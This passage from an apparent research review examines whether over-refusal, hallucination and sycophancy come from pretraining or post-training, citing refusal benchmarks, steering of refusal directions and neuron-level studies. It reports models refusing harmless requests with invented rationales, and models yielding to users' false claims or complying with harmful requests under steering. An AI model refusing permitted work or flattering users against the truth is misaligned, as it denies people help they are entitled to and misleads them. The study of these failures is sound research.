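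They classed 29 of the questions as sensitive, on subjects such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance. One asks whether the respondent would support a woman as president or prime minister. The model only has to choose a point on the survey's scale, not endorse a view, so it usually has no need to refuse. The distance between the model's answer and the national average is measured as a share of the scale's range, and accuracy is 1 minus that share. If the average is 3 on a scale from 1 to 4, an answer of 2 scores about 0.67.

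| OLMo-3-32B | Sensitive questions refused | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| SFT | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| DPO | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| RLVR | 35.7% | 0.667 |

Refusals nearly quadrupled between SFT and RLVR, while accuracy on the answered questions rose and then levelled off, so the extra refusals don't seem to reflect lost knowledge. Other results suggest the same. After DPO, Tülu 3 refused the question about a woman leader when asked to answer as a Qatari, but when asked how an average Qatari would respond, it gave almost exactly the survey average.

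Zahraei and colleagues describe refusals as rising from the base model onwards, but the base model's rate, 20.5%, was higher than the rates after SFT and DPO. The language model that judged the responses counted any non-answer as a refusal, and a base model may often fail to give a usable number. The researchers note that some base and SFT models had high non-answer rates on sensitive questions without refusing them more often than neutral ones. The base model's rate is therefore poor evidence of learned refusal, and it can't be cleanly compared with the rates at later stages.

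The judge also mistook some answers for refusals. When people checked 500 responses that it had labelled as refusals, they found a real answer in 136, often after a long disclaimer. Correcting for this reduced the average gap between refusal rates on sensitive and neutral questions from 7.3 to 6.2 points across the study's 26 models. The correction slightly increased the gap for OLMo-3-32B after DPO and RLVR, so these errors probably don't explain the rise in that model's gap.

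The small number of sensitive questions is a more serious limitation. The researchers repeated each one for several countries, which produced many responses but no new topics. With a broader set of 222 sensitive questions, one of their main results disappeared. On average, the answers that models held back were no longer closer to the surveys than the answers they gave.

The comparison also can't show which data caused the increase, because neither DPO nor RLVR is purely a safety stage. Zahraei and colleagues argue that DPO creates the tendency to refuse, partly because after DPO they found an internal feature in Tülu 3 that is linked to sensitive questions. But they tested the effect of removing that feature only in the DPO and final models, so the feature could have developed during SFT.

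Post-training doesn't always have this result. OpenAI's GPT-5 refused sensitive questions 2.9 points less often than neutral ones, and its accuracy on them, 0.756, was the highest of any model in the study. OpenAI hasn't published the training data, so it isn't possible to tell what the company did differently.

### Differences between current models

Over-refusal still varied widely between leading models in May 2026, when Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 of them on protein research for *RefusalBench*. They wrote three versions of each of 47 tasks, changing only the target protein and its level of risk. For example, a model might be asked for a molecule that binds to a well-studied human protein in the benign version, and for one that binds to a bacterial toxin in the riskiest version. Each model received the same short system prompt and answered every question five times.

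Over all 141 prompts, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Because some of these prompts are risky and a developer might reasonably want a model to refuse them, the refusal rate on the benign prompts is a more direct measure of over-refusal.

| Model | Benign prompts refused | Intermediate risk | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
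| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |

Grok 4.20 distinguished best between benign and high-risk prompts, so refusing dangerous requests doesn't require refusing most harmless ones. A later version isn't necessarily better at this. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many benign prompts as Opus 4.6, though both refused every high-risk prompt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused benign prompts more often than intermediate-risk ones. These results cover only biology, where companies may be especially cautious, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

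RefusalBench can't show which training stage produced these differences. Weidener and colleagues tested only finished products, not base models or saved copies from earlier stages, and the companies used different data at every stage. Changing the system prompt also moved the refusal rates of three models from other companies by 27 to 87 points on a smaller set of questions, without any change in training.

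Some of the refusals may not come from the model. Of the 2,223 refusals from Anthropic's four models, 99.8% cited safety policy. Weidener and colleagues consider this uniformity more typical of a fixed filter than of case-by-case judgment. They therefore attribute the high rates to Anthropic's service as a whole, which can include filters that run before or after the model. Retraining the model wouldn't stop such a filter from blocking harmless questions.

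## The view that refusal is already learned in pretraining

Researchers who vary the amount of safety data usually assume that the base model doesn't yet refuse. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) write in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that "base models do not refuse harmful requests." A base model continues text, so it may well follow a question with another question. But if base models do refuse, safety training strengthens a behavior learned in pretraining instead of creating it, and the same could be true of over-refusal.

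### Refusals by base models

According to *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du and colleagues, 2025), Kissane and colleagues tested the assumption later in 2024 and found that some base models do refuse. They gave 100 harmful requests to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to a chat version of each. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and the chat versions refused 90%. Qi and colleagues had already recorded refusals by the base versions of Llama 2 and the first Gemma, but the later experiment turned attention to what post-training adds.

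These figures show early refusal but not early over-refusal, because refusing a harmful request isn't a failure. The base and chat models each refused only about 3% of harmless requests, but those were ordinary instructions, which even models known for over-refusal, such as Llama 2, rarely refuse. Kissane and colleagues didn't test harmless prompts that sound harmful.

Their count of refusals is also rough. They looked for stock openings such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", which misses refusals that are worded differently. The count also includes what they call "incompetent refusals", in which the model declines because it can't interpret the request or can't carry it out. These replies are closer to abstentions than to safety refusals.

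Refusal rates vary considerably between base models. Du and colleagues found that the Llama-3.1-8B base model refused 21% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. After SFT, it refused 99% of harmful requests and still refused 1% of harmless ones. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) describes an OLMo base model that refused few harmful requests and an SFT version that refused nearly all of them. Small changes to the prompt can also shift a base model's behaviour, so Kissane and colleagues warned against giving much weight to the exact percentages.

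### Harmless requests that sound harmful

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, ran the missing test by giving XSTest's 250 harmless prompts to three base models and to versions they had post-trained themselves. Their SFT data contained 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 from a safety collection. One variant of SFT also trained the model to reason about whether a request was harmful before responding. Another version used ORPO, a form of preference optimization.

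| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Base model | After SFT | After SFT with reasoning | After ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4% | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0% | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.2% | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

The Gemma base model refused one prompt out of 250. Kissane and colleagues had found that the same model often refused harmful requests, in language much like a chatbot's. The two groups may have prompted it differently, but the results suggest that a base model can learn to refuse harmful requests without over-refusing. SFT created nearly all of Gemma's over-refusal.

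Qwen is the best evidence for the view that refusal is already learned in pretraining. Its base model refused 43 of the harmless prompts before any post-training, and SFT raised the number to 156. Post-training therefore amplified an existing failure, though most of the refusals were new. On a set of harmful requests that included jailbreaks, the Qwen base model also gave unsafe responses to only 33%, compared with 66% for Llama and 72% for Gemma. Both results are what one would expect if some of Qwen's pretraining data had taught it to refuse, and to refuse too broadly.

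Nguyen and colleagues also detected refusals by matching stock phrases. Base models may phrase their refusals less predictably, so the first column could be too low. But to explain the whole increase in Gemma, phrase matching would have to have missed about 90 refusals by the base model.

The Gemma model trained using SFT with reasoning refused only two of the 250 harmless prompts, and it gave fewer unsafe responses than the model with ordinary SFT. Pretraining may contribute to over-refusal, but it didn't make over-refusal inevitable in that model.

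### An internal direction shared by base and chat models

A base model's refusal rate doesn't show whether its chat version refuses for the same internal reason. To study refusal inside chat models, Arditi and colleagues compared a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless instructions. They call the average difference the refusal direction. When they strengthened activity along this direction, chat models refused harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list present continuous verbs, saying that it would be illegal and unethical.

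Arditi and colleagues then looked for the same direction in four base models. Activity along it was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones, much as in the chat versions. They concluded that safety training repurposes a representation that pretraining has already produced.

That measurement alone doesn't show that a base model uses the direction to refuse. Predicting text well probably requires some representation of harm, because people write differently about a burglary than about a birthday party. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which models represented the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. The direction in the base models could therefore represent harm and become connected to refusal only later.

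Kissane and colleagues came closer to showing that base models use the refusal direction. When they strengthened it in their three base models, refusals of harmful requests rose from about half to more than 88%, and the models also began to refuse harmless requests. In Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, the evidence suggested that the base and chat versions refuse through the same representation. In LLaMA 1, the match between the two versions was much weaker.

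Du and colleagues found less in common between the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The base model's refusal direction had little similarity to the directions in the later versions. Strengthening the base direction made the SFT version refuse 85% of harmless requests, but the final assistant refused only 8%. Strengthening the assistant's own direction made it refuse all of them. They got broadly similar results with small Qwen and Gemma models and concluded that post-training changes the refusal direction.

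These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies ran different tests. Arditi and colleagues looked in the base model for the chat model's refusal direction, while Du and colleagues tried the base model's direction in later versions. A base model could contain the material for the chat model's direction even if its own few refusals depend on something else.

A shared direction would help explain over-refusal if harmless prompts that look harmful also activate it. That would fit Lu and colleagues' conclusion that pretraining makes such prompts similar to harmful ones. But the studies of shared directions don't test this, because their harmless instructions were ordinary tasks.

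### Chatbot text in the pretraining data

One objection is that the pretraining data of modern base models includes a great deal of chatbot output. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people have posted many of its replies online, including refusals, and web crawls collect them. A base model that learned to refuse from those replies would have learned it during its own pretraining, but from the results of another model's post-training. Its refusals therefore wouldn't show that ordinary human writing teaches refusal.

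Some developers also add such text deliberately. Olmo 3's mid-training data came partly from an assistant's fine-tuning set. Qwen's developers reported that they used earlier Qwen models to write pretraining data for Qwen2 and that they included instruction data. Kissane and colleagues tested the previous version, Qwen 1.5, whose data is less well documented. It handled Qwen's chat format well, which suggests that its training data contained similar text. But Gemma 2's base model mostly repeated the request or produced nonsense when given Gemma's chat format.

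Filtering the pretraining data is another possible cause of refusal, though the available experiments don't support it as a sufficient one. Google removed some unsafe text from Gemma 2's pretraining data. If a corpus contains harmful requests but few harmful answers, a refusal becomes a more likely continuation. But in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found that a base model trained only on safe text complied with harmful prompts more often than models that had also seen rewritten harmful text and refusals.

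LLaMA 1 can be used to test the objection because its web text all dates from before ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, so chatbot transcripts can't be the only source of refusal in base models. Its refusals were often short and blunt, and many were of the incompetent kind, whereas its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. People often write that they can't help or don't know how to do something, so the model may have learned these replies from ordinary human text. The weaker match between LLaMA 1's base and chat directions also fits this explanation, although the model was less capable in general and sometimes repeated the request.

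Pythia 12B, another model from before ChatGPT, was trained on a public collection of text called the Pile. It refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers as a user and an assistant. It refused 100% when the prompt began with Vicuna's introduction, which describes an assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", though many of those refusals were incompetent. The model's parameters were the same in both tests, so the difference came entirely from the prompt.

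One explanation is that a base model predicts what a particular kind of speaker would say. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, describe the hypothesis behind this: a model can predict text better if it infers who is speaking, so pretraining teaches it to imitate many different speakers. The probability of a refusal is then

P(refusal) = Σ P(speaker | prompt) · P(refusal | speaker), summed over the possible speakers.

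Suppose that, given a short prompt, there is a 30% chance that the speaker is a careful assistant who always refuses harmful requests, and that other speakers refuse 5% of the time. The probability of refusal is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 34%. If a description of a polite assistant raises the 30% to 60%, the probability of refusal rises to 62%. Kissane and colleagues had the models choose the most probable token at each step, so a shift of this size could make a model go from complying with every request to refusing every one. The jump in refusals from 13% to 100% may therefore overstate how much the underlying probabilities changed.

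On this explanation, a base model has learned that assistants decline some requests, but it takes the role of an assistant only when the prompt calls for it. Post-training makes that role permanent. The Pythia result also doesn't show whether the same introduction would make the model refuse harmless requests. A model that often claims to be unable to help might well refuse them, and then the prompt, rather than safety training, would have caused the over-refusal.

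### Refusals added to pretraining on purpose

If text from other chatbots teaches base models to refuse, deliberately adding refusals to the pretraining data should have a stronger effect. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model, SafeLM, on modified data. They scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and rewrote harmful pages to explain the risks. They turned pages scoring 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses and explains why. To vary the dialogues, they often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or occupations. They also turned the dialogues into articles with a moral lesson.

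Before any instruction tuning, the ordinary base model continued 44% of harmful prompts in an unsafe way, compared with 11% for the safety-pretrained one. The measure counts only unsafe continuations, so the remaining responses weren't necessarily refusals. The unsafe rate also varies between laboratories, and a later group's ordinary base model had a rate of about 10% on the same prompts, slightly lower than the safety-pretrained model here.

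Maini and colleagues then instruction-tuned all the models on data that included safety examples, and every version resisted almost all direct harmful requests. The differences reappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after this fine-tuning.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
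|---|---|
| Unmodified web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| Same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| Same, with moral lessons as well | 20.0% |

Adding the refusal dialogues lowered the rate by 8.5 points. This is good evidence that a model can learn to resist harmful requests in pretraining and that the effect can outlast later training. Marking harmful passages with a special tag and steering the model away from text that the tag was likely to follow reduced the rate further, to about 8%.

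The evidence on over-refusal is less consistent. Maini and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned models 300 harmless requests on controversial subjects and had GPT-4o-mini sort the responses into helpful answers, unhelpful answers, partial refusals and full refusals. They found that safety pretraining did not increase over-refusal and that the safety-pretrained model was, if anything, more helpful. Yet in their introduction they mention "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal".

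### Over-refusal in SafeLM

In June 2026, Li, Tang and colleagues reported in *Beyond Safe Data* that SafeLM refuses ordinary requests. They compared it with two models of the same size that they had trained themselves. In one example, a user planning a trip to Japan asks for an itinerary in Shakespearean style, without commas. SafeLM declines, partly because the style is not "culturally appropriate". In another, it declines to write an advertisement for nappies on the grounds that it can't help promote children's products. Neither request resembles a harmful one, so these failures are stranger than refusing to kill a frozen process.

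Li and colleagues call the over-refusal severe, but the problem seems smaller from their figures. On 300 general prompts, SafeLM had a helpfulness score of 88.7%, compared with 93.7% for their ordinary model, a difference of about 15 prompts. When a judge compared each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, SafeLM won 38% of the time and the ordinary model 23%.

SafeLM scored 13% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions about format, while the ordinary model scored 27%. Li and colleagues attribute this gap to over-refusal too. Their explanation is plausible, since both of their example requests contain format instructions, but they don't report how many of SafeLM's failures were refusals and how many were answers in the wrong format.

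The comparison doesn't isolate pretraining. SafeLM was pretrained on six times as much text as the models from Li and colleagues, and its instruction-tuning data was also different. That data included two large safety collections, and about a tenth of it trained the model to refuse. Ordinary safety training with similar proportions has produced over-refusal in models with no special pretraining, as in the experiments by Lu and colleagues. SafeLM's strange refusals could therefore come from its pretraining, its instruction tuning or both.

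Maini and colleagues' original comparison is better controlled, because their models had nearly the same instruction tuning and differed mainly in their pretraining data. It found no extra over-refusal. However, they tested only instruction-tuned models, so the result shows how pretraining affects over-refusal after such tuning, but not how often the base models would refuse harmless requests.

Other comparisons with more closely matched training also found little or no increase in over-refusal. Sam and colleagues introduced the altered data at different points in pretraining, then gave every model the same instruction tuning. Under normal sampling, models that received the data earlier complied slightly more often with ordinary requests. Over-refusal rose slightly with earlier exposure only when the researchers steered the models away from text associated with the harmfulness tag as they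 generated responses.

Li and colleagues' own method also changes pretraining without teaching refusals directly. They inserted a short label after each passage, marking it as safe or unsafe, and kept the labels in instruction tuning. The resulting model scored 96% for helpfulness, slightly above their ordinary model. So a model can be taught to recognise harm throughout pretraining without refusing ordinary requests more often.

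Minder and colleagues added short reflections, written in the first person by an imagined assistant with a fixed set of values, to about 10% of their pretraining documents. They trained models with up to 3 billion parameters and gave all the main versions the same post-training. The models with reflections resisted jailbreaks better. They also generally avoided over-refusal, the researchers reported, when tested on harmless prompts that sound harmful from OR-Bench and XSTest. Adding the reflections only in mid-training made the models at least as resistant to jailbreaks as adding them from the start. A fairly small amount of assistant-like text, even when added late, might therefore affect how readily a model later learns to refuse.

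## Whether post-training builds new internal mechanisms or reuses old ones

If post-training mainly brings out behaviors learned in pretraining, an assistant should rely on internal structures that its base model already has. If post-training creates hallucination and over-refusal, it should build new structures or at least connect old ones in a new way. Researchers can test this by comparing the internals of a base model with those of the assistant trained from it.

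Researchers studying this question mostly use three tools. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. These features often correspond to recognisable concepts. Steering means strengthening or removing a feature while the model runs to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

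A probe can find information that the model never uses. To simplify, let s be the strength of an internal signal that a name is unfamiliar, and let w be the weight that later layers give this signal, so that it adds w·s to the model's score for abstaining. Pretraining might produce s = 3 for unfamiliar names but leave w at 0, so the base model never abstains because of the signal. If post-training raises w to 2, the signal adds 6. A probe measures s, so it works equally well in both models. Steering changes s, and the effect on abstention reveals w, but only in the model that researchers steer. Finding a signal in a base model therefore doesn't show that pretraining caused the assistant's behaviour.

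### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a signal of this kind in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched sparse autoencoders trained on the base models for features that were active on one group but not the other.

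The best features worked for all four kinds of entity. One was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the nonexistent player "Wilson Brown" and the nonexistent film "20 Angry Men". In a check on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-entity features were more active and the known-entity features were less active.

Next, they steered the chat versions, which Google had trained to decline some questions to reduce hallucination. On 100 questions about unknown entities, strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model abstain almost every time. When they removed the feature's direction from the model's weights, the model abstained much less. Removal is better evidence of the feature's normal role, because steering added a signal about twice as strong as the model's usual activity in those layers.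 Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced abstention only slightly, though in one example it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Ferrando and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed a mechanism from pretraining. In the simplified picture, pretraining supplied s and post-training raised w. On plain factual prompts, some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, attend to a name to retrieve facts about it. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made them attend to the name less, even when the name was familiar. The feature may therefore have controlled the recall of facts before post-training connected it to abstention.

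The signal has less influence on a model's answers about its own knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew a particular entity, the 2-billion-parameter model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities, and steering shifted its answers only slightly.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes how an assistant can decline to answer when it doesn't recognise an entity. The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when the model replies to a user, and that features for familiar entities suppress. The model therefore answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about "Michael Batkin", a name it doesn't recognise. When the researchers strengthened the features for known answers, the model named a sport for Batkin too.

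This arrangement can fail when the model recognises a name but can recall little else. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a well-known one that he didn't write. Recognising his name had probably suppressed the default, even though the model couldn't recall a suitable paper.

Anthropic traced these features only in the finished assistant, so the study doesn't show directly when they formed. But features that respond to the format of a conversation with an assistant help activate the default of abstaining, which suggests that post-training created this behavior or at least made it the default. On this account, both stages contribute to an error like the one about Karpathy, because pretraining left a gap in the model's knowledge and the safeguard added in post-training failed to detect it. Reinforcement learning on answerable problems could also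 reduce abstention just by weakening the default, without removing any knowledge.

### Neurons that predict wrong answers

The case for an origin in pretraining is more direct in Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*. They looked for individual neurons that are more active when an assistant gives a false answer. From TriviaQA, they chose 1,000 questions that a model got right in all ten attempts and 1,000 that it got wrong in all ten without abstaining. They then measured how much each neuron in the feed-forward layers contributed while the model wrote the answer itself:

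contribution of neuron j = ‖h_j‖ / ‖h‖

Here h is the layer's whole output and h_j is the part that comes from neuron j. The researchers trained a classifier to predict false answers from these contributions, with a penalty that pushed most neurons' weights to zero. They call the neurons left with positive weights H-Neurons. These made up between one in 100,000 and one in 3,000 of each model's neurons.

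The researchers tested these detectors on single answers, half right and half wrong, so guessing would score about 50%. They also used questions about invented things, such as who makes the medicine "volor pri octacap".

| Model | TriviaQA, H-Neurons | TriviaQA, random neurons | Invented things, H-Neurons | Invented things, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4% | 61.7% | 91.1% | 80.9% |
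| Mistral-Small-24B | 81.0% | 61.1% | 86.6% | 57.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9% | 62.0% | 71.9% | 56.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6% | 65.2% | 95.9% | 58.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 56.1% | 43.1% | 50.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 68.4% | 96.7% | 69.6% |

H-Neurons did better than an equal number of random neurons everywhere except on invented things in Llama-3.1-8B, where they did worse than guessing.

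Gao and colleagues then applied the same detectors, without retraining, to the answers of each model's base version. The detectors ranked false answers above true ones much more often than chance in all six base models and on all three question sets. For the two Mistral models on TriviaQA, the AUROC was above 0.86.

They also ranked all the neurons by how much their weights changed during post-training, from 0 for the most changed to 1 for the least. Neurons picked at random would average 0.5. H-Neurons averaged about 0.97 in Mistral-Small and more than 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models. The researchers conclude that hallucination begins in pretraining and that instruction tuning largely preserves the neurons behind it.

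The transfer to base models is good evidence that the signal comes from pretraining, but weaker evidence that these neurons cause base models to hallucinate, because questions that a model always gets wrong tend to be about more obscure things, and the detector may partly respond to obscurity. The ranks are also little evidence of function. They are relative to other neurons, so they don't give the absolute size of any change. A neuron with unchanged weights can also behave differently if its inputs from earlier layers change, or have a different effect if later layers use its output differently.

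Steering gives better evidence of what the neurons do in assistants. Amplifying them generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise, such as that cats have feathers, to give up a right answer when a user doubted it, and to comply with harmful requests. Gao and colleagues therefore describe the neurons as promoting "over-compliance", or satisfying the user at the expense of truth or safety. They didn't report the same experiment on base models, so they have shown that the signal exists before post-training but not that it already produces this behaviour.

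The result also suggests a link between hallucination and over-refusal. If weakening the neurons makes a model less likely to invent an answer and more likely to refuse a harmful request, it might also make the model refuse harmless ones. The experiments didn't measure over-refusal, but the researchers warn that simply suppressing the neurons isn't enough, because a model must also stay helpful.

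The signal probably doesn't belong to a fixed set of neurons either. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained probes on the internal states of three base models as they read true and false answers. When they selected the 20 most useful units on each of five overlapping parts of the data, only four units appeared every time. About 200 units, or 5% of the total, recovered 98% of the full probe's performance.

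Their units are coordinates of the model's running internal state, whereas H-Neurons are in the feed-forward layers, so the results don't contradict each other. Lee and colleagues suggest that a small group of neurons could cause hallucination while many others reflect it. But when many units carry similar information and a method keeps only a few, which ones it keeps is somewhat arbitrary.

Like Gao and colleagues, they found that the signal was present before instruction tuning, since their probes already worked well in base models. Instruction tuning made the signal slightly clearer, raising the average AUROC across three datasets from 0.951 to 0.959 in Llama-3.1-8B.

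### Knowledge, truth, refusal and confidence

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, cited in the previous section for its results on refusal, is the most direct comparison of matched pairs. Du and colleagues examined four things in the same models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

To locate factual knowledge, they used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They ran the model on the false statement but replaced its internal state at one token and one layer with the corresponding state from the true statement. If the model's output moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", that location held relevant information. Repeating this for every token and layer produced a map of where the knowledge is stored.

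The maps for the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. The researchers set values in the lower half of each map's range to zero, so these correlations mostly reflect how well the strongest locations match.

They also moved internal states between models. States from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained one, but those from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. Post-training therefore kept the old representations of facts and added new ones that the base model couldn't use.

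They calculated a truthfulness direction from true and false statements, using much the same method as for the refusal direction. It can be used as a probe or for steering. The table shows how well the base model's directions worked in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Test on the instruct model | Its own direction | The base model's direction |
|---|---|---|
| True and false statements about cities told apart | 94.7% | 95.9% |
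| True and false statements of general fact told apart | 82.5% | 80.9% |
| Harmful requests refused after removing the refusal direction (98% before) | 1% | 95% |

The base model's truthfulness direction was about as effective as the instruct model's own at making the instruct model call false statements true and true ones false. But removing the base model's refusal direction hardly reduced the instruct model's refusals, and adding it had rarely caused them in the test described earlier. The instruct model must therefore refuse through something that post-training added or substantially changed.

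Removing a direction taken from a separate SFT model had an intermediate effect, lowering the instruct model's refusals of harmful requests to 36%. The SFT model came from Tülu 3 and the instruct model from Meta. They share a base model but went through different post-training programmes, so the comparison can't show what changed after SFT or whether a refusal mechanism developed gradually from stage to stage.

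The result on truthfulness also covers only statements that someone else supplied. Lee and colleagues found in a small trial that a direction learned from such statements may not detect a model's own false answers. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, probing supplied answers gave an AUROC of 0.943, but applying the direction from those answers to the model's own answers gave 0.477, no better than chance. An assistant can therefore inherit its base model's ability to judge statements without being able to use the same signal to catch its own hallucinations. The detectors from Gao and colleagues avoid this problem because they learned from the models' own answers.

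Du and colleagues examined "entropy neurons", which make a model more or less certain of the same answer by scaling the scores of all possible next tokens up or down without changing their order. A change in these neurons could explain why assistants are overconfident. But the base and post-trained models had mostly the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, so the researchers conclude that these neurons don't explain the difference in confidence.

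But they selected and compared the neurons by their weights, without measuring their activity. The same neuron could affect confidence differently if post-training changed its inputs. Whatever the cause, the underlying information seems to remain intact, since Tan and colleagues could recover well-calibrated probabilities from an assistant's final internal state.

### Errors taken from the user

An assistant can also state a falsehood because the user stated it first, even if the model answers correctly when left alone. Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, tested this on four matched pairs. They began with multiple-choice questions that each model could answer, then added a paragraph arguing for a wrong option. One such paragraph argued that Virginia was the first US state, because the English founded Jamestown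 there in 1607. (The right answer is Delaware.)

The paragraph appeared in either a user message or an earlier assistant turn. The table shows how often models switched to the wrong answer on questions from Natural Questions.

| Model | From the user, base | From the user, instruct | From the assistant, base | From the assistant, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 52.3% | 77.3% | 66.4% | 47.0% |
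| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.7% | 92.4% | 65.9% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.6% | 84.6% | 78.7% | 86.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.6% | 84.3% | 62.4% | 82.9% |

Instruction tuning made all four models accept the user's misinformation more often, and it had the same effect on the other two question sets. Han and colleagues argue that it makes a model rely less on the assistant's text and more on the user's. This describes Llama-3-8B well, but the other three models also accepted the paragraph more often when it came from the assistant, so they seem to have become more willing to follow any document in the conversation.

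Some of this is because the prompt told the models to answer "based on the document", and a model that follows instructions better will do so more reliably. When the researchers added an instruction to use the model's own knowledge if the document seemed wrong, GPT-4o's acceptance of misinformation on Natural Questions fell by an average of 69%, but the four open models' rates barely changed. The researchers also made up a conversation format for the base models, which could have lowered those models' rates.

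Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for the components behind this kind of error. They used science questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly until the user wrote something like "I believe the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. For each attention head, they replaced its output with its output from the same question without the opinion, then measured how far the right answer recovered:

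effect = (Δ_replaced − Δ_opinion) / (Δ_plain − Δ_opinion)

Δ is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the user's answer. If the opinion lowers Δ from 4 to −2 and the replacement raises it to −1.4, the effect is 0.6/6 = 0.1, so that head accounts for about a tenth of the shift.

One group of heads, in the first half of the network, carried the user's opinion, and another, in the second half, retrieved the answer. Replacing the outputs of four opinion heads reduced agreement with the user's wrong answer from 100% of these cases to 13.5%. The model used mostly the same heads when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, so these heads weren't simply copying a word or letter. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", the model relied on a largely different set, some of which seemed to suppress its original answer.

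Chen and colleagues then repeated the main measurement on the Llama-3.1-8B base model, replacing the user's opinion with the bare sentence "The answer is (B)." They gave the instruct model the same sentence for comparison. Nine of the ten strongest retrieval heads were the same in both models, and their average effect was 0.117 in the base model and 0.118 in the instruct model. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads were also the same, but the instruct model's ten strongest opinion heads had an average effect of 0.116 in that model and only 0.051 in the base model.

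This is better evidence of amplification than a signal found with a probe, because the experiment measured what the heads do in both models. The base model already used the opinion heads, and they had more influence after post-training. The doubling probably overstates the change, since choosing the strongest heads in one model favours that model in the comparison. A line fitted to all the early heads suggests an increase of about a third. The instruct model also received prompts in its chat format, while the base model received plain text, so the format may account for part of the difference.

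Pretraining could plausibly produce such heads, because when ordinary text has just stated an answer, repeating it is usually a good prediction, whoever wrote it. This repetition becomes a failure only when the model is supposed to notice that the user is wrong.

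## Experiments that can separate the stages

Base models are hard to compare with assistants for several reasons, including the difference in prompt format in Chen and colleagues' comparison. Some of these problems are easy to fix, but separating the training stages takes a different kind of experiment.

### Problems with testing base models

To find out whether a difference comes from the training or the prompt, researchers can test both the base model and the post-trained model twice, once with worked examples and once in the chat format. Using only one prompt may put one of the models at a disadvantage.

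Worked examples with correct answers also make a base model less likely to imitate texts that include mistakes on purpose, but the model may still imitate them. Chan and colleagues found such texts in Olmo 2's pretraining corpus, including a passage about a "common mistake in applying the demand and supply framework".

Base models seldom abstain unless the prompt shows them how. A count of wrong answers can therefore make post-training look helpful just because the assistant has learned that "I don't know" is an acceptable reply. Researchers can compare how readily the models guess by including abstentions among the prompt's worked examples, and can compare what the models know by also running a version of the test in which every model has to answer.

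Another problem is that Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data in Olmo 3's mid-training. A comparison that starts from this base model therefore misses whatever the model learned from that data.

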